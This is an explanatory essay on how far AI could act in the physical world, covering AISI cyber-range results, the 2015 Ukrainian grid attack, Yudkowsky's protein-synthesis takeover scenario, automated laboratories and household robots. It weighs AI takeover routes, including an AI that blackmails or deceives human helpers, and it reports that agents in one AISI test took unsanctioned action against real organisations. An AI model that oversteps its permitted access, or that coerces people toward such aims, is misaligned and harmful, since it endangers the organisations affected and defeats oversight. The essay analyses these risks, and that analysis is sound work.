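The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that these steps are checkpoints in a largely fixed order, so the number completed shows how far a model got.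 AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32.

AISI also sets shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. A real intrusion is harder because the intruder must link dozens of steps over hours or days and keep track of what they have learned.

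At the start of each attempt on the range, the evaluators place the model inside the network and tell it to attack, whereas a real intruder would first have to get in. The model then works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

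| Published | Model | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not stated |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | not stated |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Leading US models | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the July results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

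Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish exactly three attempts out of ten about as often as exactly six, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may be closer than they look. The progress since Opus 4.6, which never finished, is much clearer. Models have also improved on AISI's shorter tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and solved the longest tasks so consistently that AISI can no longer measure their limits this way.

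Kimi K3 scored much lower than the leading American models, but its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, has released its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can run it on their own computers, where Moonshot can't monitor or withdraw it. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities. People who download an open model can often remove its safeguards themselves.

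### What the simulation leaves out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders and does not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access to them, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

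Defenders matter because they make mistakes costly. On an undefended network, a model can keep trying a step until it works, which is how people escape the compounding of errors in a long repair. On a defended network, each attempt may alert somebody. Suppose that an intruder would finish 60% of the time if left alone, and that at each of the 32 steps the defenders have an independent probability $d$ of noticing and stopping it. The chance of finishing is then

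$$0.6 \times (1-d)^{32}.$$

If $d$ is 2%, this comes to about 0.31, and if $d$ is 5%, it falls to about 0.12. Even fairly weak defences would stop most attempts at a long attack. But at $85 an attempt, an attacker could try many companies, some of which have nobody monitoring their networks.

Evidence about stronger defences comes mostly from companies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown weaknesses across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both statements can be true, because a system can be well protected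 without being fully hardened. AI agents entered real organisations' systems without permission in 2026, and AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real organisations.

### From office computers to industrial controls

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which operates machinery in factories and utilities. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is not evidence that it would have done badly on the industrial part. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

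That result shows that a model can sometimes get from an office network to simulated industrial controls. It is weaker evidence about a working factory, where staff might notice a problem and equipment often differs between sites. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The article argues that the few intruders who reach machinery differ mainly in how well they understand it.

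AI could help with part of this. A language model may contain a great deal of general information about pumps and motors, since people have written so much about them. But the AI would still need to find out how a particular factory uses its pumps, and some of that may be known only to the people who work there.

### The Ukrainian power cut of 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders used a network to cut off power in western Ukraine. It was the first confirmed cyber operation to take down energy infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services. The intruders were people, but an equally skilled AI with the same access could presumably do as much.

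The electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, investigated the attack with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* describes how one company lost 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 p.m. Substations change the voltage of electricity and direct it towards customers. The company first thought that about 80,000 customers had lost power, but E-ISAC and SANS explain that the total rose to about 225,000 when it emerged that the intruders had attacked three companies. In some areas, the power was off for as long as six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

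The intruders spent much longer preparing than the power was out. They began studying a utility's systems about six months before the attacks, which they carried out within 30 minutes of one another, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. An AI might need less time to prepare, but AISI's tests don't measure this well because the model starts inside a fairly small network that was deliberately built with a path for the attack.

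The companies restored the supply by switching to manual operation, which staff had to carry out at the substations, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. Full recovery took much longer. All three companies were still operating under constraints when an American government team published its findings in February 2016, according to Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

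### What a command can make a machine do

An intruder can command only machines that take instructions from a computer. A substation's circuit breakers are large switches, and many have motors or other mechanisms that let an operator open and close them from a control room. Most kitchen taps have no such mechanism, so an AI could not turn them off through a network, however skilled it was with computers.

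A connected machine can do only what its moving parts allow. An intruder can use a breaker to cut off a town's power, and whoever regains control can reconnect it, but nobody can use the breaker to replace a burnt-out transformer or put a fallen power line back up. Those jobs take people with vehicles, tools and spare parts, or robots that can do the same work.

Within these limits, commands can do lasting damage. In a 2007 experiment, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent from a computer. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The plant's staff replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

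Engineers protect some machinery with devices that don't need a computer. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a fuse melts when too much current flows through it. An intruder can't disable either device by sending it a command. But other safety systems are computers, which an intruder might be able to reach.

Robots are an important exception to the rule that connected machines have narrow uses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently smart AI could take over existing robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most of these are arms fixed to a factory floor, each with a tool for a particular job. A smarter AI could make such an arm do new things with objects within its reach, but couldn't make it leave the factory to repair a substation.

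The same limits apply when an AI has permission. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a Google and DeepMind system that adjusted the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a separate control system checked before applying. Operators could take back control at any time. The AI ran the equipment more efficiently than they had, reducing the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average, but a technician would still have to fix a pump that seized up.

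An AI in a control system depends on whatever sensors the site has, as Luna depends on its cameras. The sensors may show that a breaker is open and carrying no current, but probably not that a tree is leaning on the line outside or that an engineer is working beside the equipment.

### How quickly people can intervene

People on site have an advantage over a remote intruder, because they can often disconnect a machine from the network and work it by hand. The intruder has an advantage in speed. Once inside a company's control system, it can send commands to many places at almost the same time, while a repair crew can be in only one. If crews have to visit $N$ substations, each visit takes $t$ hours including travel, and there are $c$ crews, then restoring them all takes about

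$$T = \frac{N t}{c} \text{ hours}.$$

The Ukrainian company that lost 30 substations restored them in three hours. If each visit took an hour, it would have needed ten crews. Ten crews would need 30 hours to restore 300 substations, and people would start to run short of heat and water. In practice, crews would restore the most important places first, and restoring one substation may bring back several others.

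The large number of copies in Karnofsky's argument would matter here, because many copies of an AI could study many electricity companies at once, whereas human intruders have to choose a few targets. The copies would still need a way into each company, and the companies could warn each other after the first attack.

Defenders' own automation could also slow recovery from an attack. A company that removes its manual controls, or dismisses the people who know how to use them, saves money in ordinary years but depends more on its network. If intruders then took control of that network, sending someone to a substation to operate it by hand would be of little use.

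Shutting a grid down also requires much less than restoring it. In Ukraine, the intruders cut the supply remotely, but the companies needed staff at the substations to bring it back. An AI that depended on the same grid would need staff there too.

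## Laboratory science through other people's hands and automated laboratories

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a couple of laboratory assistants. Those assistants could give it far more power over the physical world than breaking into a power company's network would, because a laboratory can produce things that never existed before, while a network intruder can only make existing machines do what they already can.

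Yudkowsky described an earlier version of this route in his essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) retells it in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, where it asked readers for more scenarios. In the scenario, the AI works out how to design proteins that fold into the shapes it needs, then emails the matching DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order. Someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled receives the vials by courier and mixes their contents. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound, and the AI uses it to build better ones.

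Using AI to predict and design proteins is now fairly ordinary. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could, and language models have since begun designing new ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins that bind tightly to a target, as many drugs do. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them.

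Nobody has built anything like the molecular machine in the second half. The AI in the story has to get it right without testing the parts, and protein designers can't yet do that. According to Anthropic, 10% to 15% is a typical success rate for designed binders. Suppose the machine needed ten different proteins and each design had an independent 15% chance of working. All ten would work with probability

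$$0.15^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Ordering twenty versions of each protein would give a 96% chance that at least one version of a given protein worked, but somebody would have to test them to find out which. Making a binder is also probably easier than making a moving part, because a binder only has to stick to something.

A superintelligent AI might design proteins far better than this. Yudkowsky also thinks such a mind would need very little evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. But a falling apple obeys a few simple laws, whereas a cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule whose details are accidents of evolution. Some of those details are in no database, so an AI could learn them only if somebody measured them.

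### Novices with a chatbot

The person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's story apparently needs no skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how far AI can make up for a lack of skill in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they let 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, use a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

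The researchers randomly assigned 76 of the 153 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Both groups got goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

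Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, and the main outcome was how many people completed all three. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with the models to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

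The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none, but it is evidence against the claim that these models could turn a beginner into a competent technician within eight weeks.

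The models did help people get started. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This group also succeeded about six days sooner on one core task. But people also need to do the later steps correctly, often by hand.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how fast to pour or what a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to put in writing. The models' advice was also sometimes wrong. In one task, people who used the models submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. An experienced biologist might have caught these errors, but a beginner can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, or know what to ask next.

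Participants could also have used the models better. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Yet in the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more or uploaded more pictures were not detectably more successful. Between weeks two and eight, people with access came to think the models helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

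These models were old by the standards of 2026. Most participants did their work before GPT-5 came out on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended, and newer models may make fewer mistakes and interpret photographs better. The AI in the trial also only advised participants, and only when they asked. An AI in charge of the work could require a photograph after every step. It could also hire trained technicians, as Luna hired painters, and the assistants whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine may well be trained. The trial is poor evidence about what an AI could do with trained assistants.

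### A laboratory run by GPT-5

An automated laboratory removes most of the need for skilled hands. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory in Boston. Its instruments stand on carts with robotic arms, and a track carries plastic plates of samples between them. Each plate has 384 small wells, so the machines can test many mixtures at once.

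The task was to make a standard protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, and software checked that the laboratory could carry them out. The machines then combined the ingredients, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. Six rounds took six months.

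| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed during or before the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Ingredients that the machines could dispense more evenly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change described |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, a paper on the previous best recipe, fuller data, better DNA and cell extract |
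| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change described |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The paper's total for these rounds is 29,527 recipes, about 1,500 more than the sum of its figures for each round. Including other tests, the laboratory tried about 36,000.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published result. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. But these figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes, and Smith and colleagues describe people doing such tests by hand. One of the best recipes, when tried on twelve other proteins, made only six in quantities large enough to see with a standard method.

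It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, just after people had supplied better materials, new tools for the model and the earlier record-holders' paper. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients in that paper before seeing it. The team reports no comparison with ordinary optimisation software or with human scientists using the same machines, so the experiment can't show that GPT-5 chose better recipes than they would have.

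People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the instructions that controlled the instruments. When GPT-5's notes reported that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed some of them. They also bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 requested. It suggested various enzymes too, but most were not for sale, so the experiments did not include them.

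Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well contained nothing but two sugars. The error rate was low partly because software checked the designs and rejected some. The team expected these rejections, so it had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed.

Protein synthesis suits this kind of laboratory unusually well. The machines only have to move small amounts of liquid, which takes much less dexterity than peeling an orange, and the brightness of a glowing protein provides a quick numerical score. An AI could not use the same equipment to dissect an animal or repair a jammed robotic arm. But for experiments the equipment can handle, an AI can already do most of the design and interpretation, while people do largely routine work.

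### Who found the enzyme

Anthropic made the bolder claim, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), that its own AI had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a natural defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the new system might have similar uses.

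According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 cases for closer study. One copy noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of the enzymes in some viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic called the system ART and estimated that the analysis would have taken an expert weeks or months.

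The biologists chose the question. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they also gave Claude five example enzymes to start from. Other scientists had collected the DNA from seawater, soil and elsewhere.

People also did all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the first physical evidence came from another team's experiment, published in 2022. That team had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria, and its data showed that the repeated sequences produce many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into laboratory bacteria and again found small RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme works or what the system is for. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results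 were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had done the reasoning alone. He told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent application the next year. His group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, with help from the same 2022 data. The group had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude, including drafts of a paper and of his dissertation.

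Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, though he concedes that coincidences happen. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme but claims credit for spotting the repeats beside it.

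According to Anthropic, Claude spotted a pattern that few biologists knew about in a day of searching, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, some of the credit for the reasoning belongs to him. A complete record of what the 950 copies did might help settle this, though it might not show what the model had absorbed in training. Either way, experiments are still needed to find out what the system does.

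### How much faster thinking can make research

Suppose that one cycle of research, from an idea to a result that suggests the next idea, takes 100 days, of which people spend 30 thinking and 70 waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking $s$ times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3/s}.$$

An AI that thinks ten times as fast gives a factor of about 1.37. Even if thinking took no time at all, the factor would only be

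$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43.$$

The cycle would still take 70 days. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors does not speed up the part of a job they can't share.

The figures of 30 and 70 are invented, and the right ones differ between fields. A mathematician may need no experiments, while a doctor testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks may have to wait five years. But the calculation shows why an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a biologist won't necessarily make discoveries a thousand times as fast.

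An AI could also shorten the 70 days or go through the cycle fewer times, and one way is to run experiments in parallel. Warming 480 plates for 20 hours each, one after another, would have taken the Boston laboratory 400 days, but it handled many of them together and finished all six rounds in six months. Experiments can run in parallel only when they don't depend on each other's results. Doing so would not shorten the heart-attack trial, because even a larger group of patients has to be followed for long enough.

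Much of the waiting may be unrelated to the biology. Six rounds of 20-hour reactions take only five days in total, but the last three rounds in Boston took two months, or about 20 days each. Smith and colleagues don't say exactly where the time went, though they mention busy periods when mixtures stayed in the incubator longer than planned. Preparing materials and improving the process presumably took time as well. An AI with more machines and better-organised helpers might therefore work several times faster even if the reactions took just as long. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise identifies repeated rounds of experiments as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and presents automated laboratories as the way to remove it.

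Choosing better experiments would reduce the number of rounds. If instant thinking also halved the rounds needed, research would go

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 2.9$$

times as fast. A researcher who asks the wrong question can waste a decade, so in some fields the benefit could be much larger.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Biologists now often use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape instead of spending months finding it in the laboratory. However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures, most of which people had worked out by experiment over half a century. A simulation of something nobody has measured well may be wrong, and checking it takes an experiment.

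Amodei discussed these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He listed five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- a lack of data;
- complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead;
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and unwillingness to change;
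- the laws of physics.

He argued that an AI would run into these limits at first but gradually find ways around most of them, though not around the laws of physics. For example, it might invent a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about ten times. Using the figures above, even if thinking took no time, a tenfold speedup would require cutting the time spent on experiments from 70 days to 10.

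His best argument for such a large gain concerns ideas that came late. Scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The cycle of 30 and 70 days doesn't include such delays, because nobody was running the experiment. An AI that saw this use for CRISPR in 1990 might have saved two decades, although biologists would still have had to discover how the system worked before turning it into a tool.

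Yudkowsky's scenario needs much more than a tenfold gain, because its AI skips trial and error and gets a new kind of machine from one delivery of vials. An AI that needed fifty rounds of tests would have to keep its helpers working and its orders arriving for months. Each order would also give somebody a chance to notice, since many companies that make DNA check what customers order.

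## Housework in homes the robot has never seen

The machines in Ginkgo's laboratory handle identical plastic plates that always arrive in the same position. Homes are harder for robots because people arrange them to suit themselves, and no two households own the same things. Housework therefore tests whether an AI with a body can work in a place its makers did not prepare.

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, ran a large test of this kind in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robot, controlled by a neural network called Helix 2.5. The robot completed 56% of its trials, against 9% for a comparable network that had not first learned from recordings of human behaviour. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes. But Figure chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them,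 and Gulf News points out that the results have had no independent peer review.

### What the robot had and hadn't seen before

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for the robot's three tasks. To tidy a living room, it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute per toy. It had to fold each towel in no more than three minutes so that the four corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth, with a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The robot got no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

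Figure calls the test zero-shot, meaning the robot had no training on the homes or objects in it. The company collected no data in the 30 homes and, for each task, used the same network in all of them. An AI model and human reviewers checked that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in the data Figure had used to teach the three tasks.

But Figure had taught the robot those tasks in other places. A robot that practises on some beds and then makes an unfamiliar one has transferred a skill, which is useful, but it hasn't worked out for itself how to make a bed. People also helped a little. In one of Figure's videos, someone hands the robot the basket for the toys, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

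The robot made the bed in 67% of trials, folded the towels in 62% and put away all the toys in 40%, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials overall, which matches those percentages exactly if each task had 140 trials. Chance could move the overall figure by about five points either way, or somewhat more if trials in the same home tended to succeed or fail together. That is far too little to explain the difference between 9% and 56%.

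### Learning from other people's chores

The difference came from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Anyone can download an app, film themselves folding laundry or changing a car's oil, and get paid. By the time Figure announced the project in *Introducing Index*, people had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years of human work a day. Figure's software removes poor recordings and near-duplicates and describes the rest in words.

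To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained two networks with the same design on the same data for the three tasks. The one that started from random numbers completed 9% of trials, while the one that started from what it had learned from Index completed 56%.

According to Infobae, none of the three test tasks makes up more than 1.9% of Index. Figure offers this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on a large number of videos of those tasks. But Index is enormous. At the rate Figure gave, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about a month of continuous footage before filtering. The network's training videos probably showed many people making beds, and towels much like the test towels, even if they never showed the particular beds and towels in the test.

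The comparison is also relevant to the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. Both networks controlled the same kind of robot, so the motors, hands and cameras can't explain why one did six times as well as the other. On these three chores, software was the main limit for the weaker network. The experiment can't show how many of the remaining failures an even better network would prevent.

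Figure expects more data to help. It trained four networks of the same size on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and their errors in predicting movements fell steadily. It also used the runs with less data to predict, very accurately, the error of the network trained on the most. However, Figure forecast only the error in predicting movements, which can fall without the robot making proportionally more beds.

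### From camera images to movement

Helix 2.5 is a robot foundation model, a neural network that is trained on a broad range of behaviour and that engineers can then direct or adapt to a particular job. In April 2026 another company, Physical Intelligence of San Francisco, published *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a detailed description of its own model of the same name. The paper explains how the model turns a request such as "clean the kitchen" into movement.

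1. Up to four cameras on the robot supply pictures of the present moment and the last few seconds. Sensors report the position of each joint.
2. A planning network turns the request into a short instruction for the next step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these instructions.
3. A separate image generator can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later if the step goes well.
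4. The largest part of π0.7 takes in the pictures, the joint positions and the text. It started as Gemma 3, a Google language model that also handles images, and has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
5. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the larger network's internal results to produce 50 movement commands. On most of the company's robots, these cover one second.
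6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces new ones from fresh pictures.

The language model contributes what it learned from text and images on the internet, including what a fridge is and what people mean by "the largest plate". The action expert produces the commands directly, so the language model doesn't have to put every movement into words.

The action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement. This method, called flow matching, is useful because there are often several good ways to do something. For example, a robot can reach around either side of a bottle to pick up the mug behind it, but a network that learned the average of the two movements would knock the bottle over.

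During training, the model sees recordings of robots at work and learns to produce the movements that came next. In mathematical terms, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H} \mid \mathbf{o}_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recordings, $\mathbf{o}_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently sensed, and $\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H}$ is its next $H$ movements. The context $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains the instruction and anything else the model is told about the task. The formula rewards a model for giving a high probability to the movements that the robot in the recording actually made. (The action expert uses an approximation, because flow matching doesn't give an exact probability.)

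Many of the recordings show people teleoperating robots in laboratories and ordinary homes. Others show robots controlled by earlier models, sometimes badly. Physical Intelligence also used videos of people doing tasks by hand, robot data from other groups, and pictures and text from the web.

A model that copied all of this would copy the mistakes too, so the researchers labelled recordings with how long the task took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. When the robot works, they ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a faster time than in about 85% of the recordings of that task. The model can then learn from a clumsy attempt what happens when a shirt slips, without imitating the attempt.

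Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, four with the labels and four without. In each group, the models learned from the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the results of the models that had labels, but could worsen the results of those that didn't.

The generated pictures help when an instruction conflicts with what the robot learned in training. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from a microwave to a fridge. When the researchers asked for the second task, the pictures were critical to success. The image generator had learned from a huge number of web images, so it could draw food inside a fridge even though the robot had never practiced putting it there.

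### A sweet potato in an air fryer

Physical Intelligence went beyond Figure's test of familiar tasks in new homes by also trying tasks it had not deliberately taught the robot. In one, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer.

When the robot first received only the overall request, it did part of the job after a few false starts but never finished, according to Physical Intelligence's shorter account of the work, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person then talked it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Nobody moved the robot's arms by remote control.

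The researchers then trained the planning network on the spoken instructions from several such sessions. Afterwards the robot could load the air fryer without a coach about as successfully as with one. The same method worked on four other new tasks.

The robot could therefore already make most of the necessary movements, but it couldn't choose them in the right order. A person supplied the plan for this task, and anyone who had used an air fryer could have given the same instructions over the phone.

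The researchers searched the training data to see how new the task was, and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home and some related material in a public collection. They say that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks a model has never seen. In general, they report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or tasks that are new to a particular robot.

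A capable language model might take over the coach's role, since its training text includes plenty of appliance manuals. Anthropic has tested language models as supervisors of networks that, like π0.7, turn images and instructions into movement. Supervision made the results slightly worse overall, because the language models sometimes interfered when the network was doing fine. But the strongest language models improved the results on tasks that the network could not do alone. A more capable language model can therefore already improve an existing robot's performance a little, but it needs a network trained on movement to do so. Language models that tried to control a robot arm directly did far worse.

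### Sixty-one actions in a row

Housework consists of many small actions, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how a robot running Helix 02, the predecessor of Helix 2.5, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help. The task took 61 actions, including closing a drawer with its hip because its hands were full.

On the same assumptions as in the example of the 20-step plumbing repair, a robot that gets each action right with probability $p$ completes the whole job with probability $p^{61}$:

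$$0.99^{61} \approx 0.54, \qquad 0.999^{61} \approx 0.94.$$

A robot that gets 99 actions out of 100 right would fail at the dishwasher almost half the time. It would have to get 999 out of 1,000 right to finish 94% of the time.

It could also correct its mistakes. Suppose the robot notices and can undo a share $r$ of its failures, and gets one more try at each of those actions. An action then succeeds with probability

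$$q = p + (1-p)\,r\,p.$$

If $p$ is 0.99 and $r$ is 0.9, then $q$ is about 0.9989, and $q^{61}$ is about 0.94. Recovering from nine in ten mistakes therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many, and it may be easier.

Helix 2.5 does recover from some mistakes. In one video its first attempt to pick up the last item failed, so it tried again from another angle, and Figure says it will walk around a bed to fix a bad fold in the covers. It still put away all the toys in only 40% of trials. With 14 toys, and if the toys were independent, that corresponds to a success rate per toy of

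$$0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94,$$

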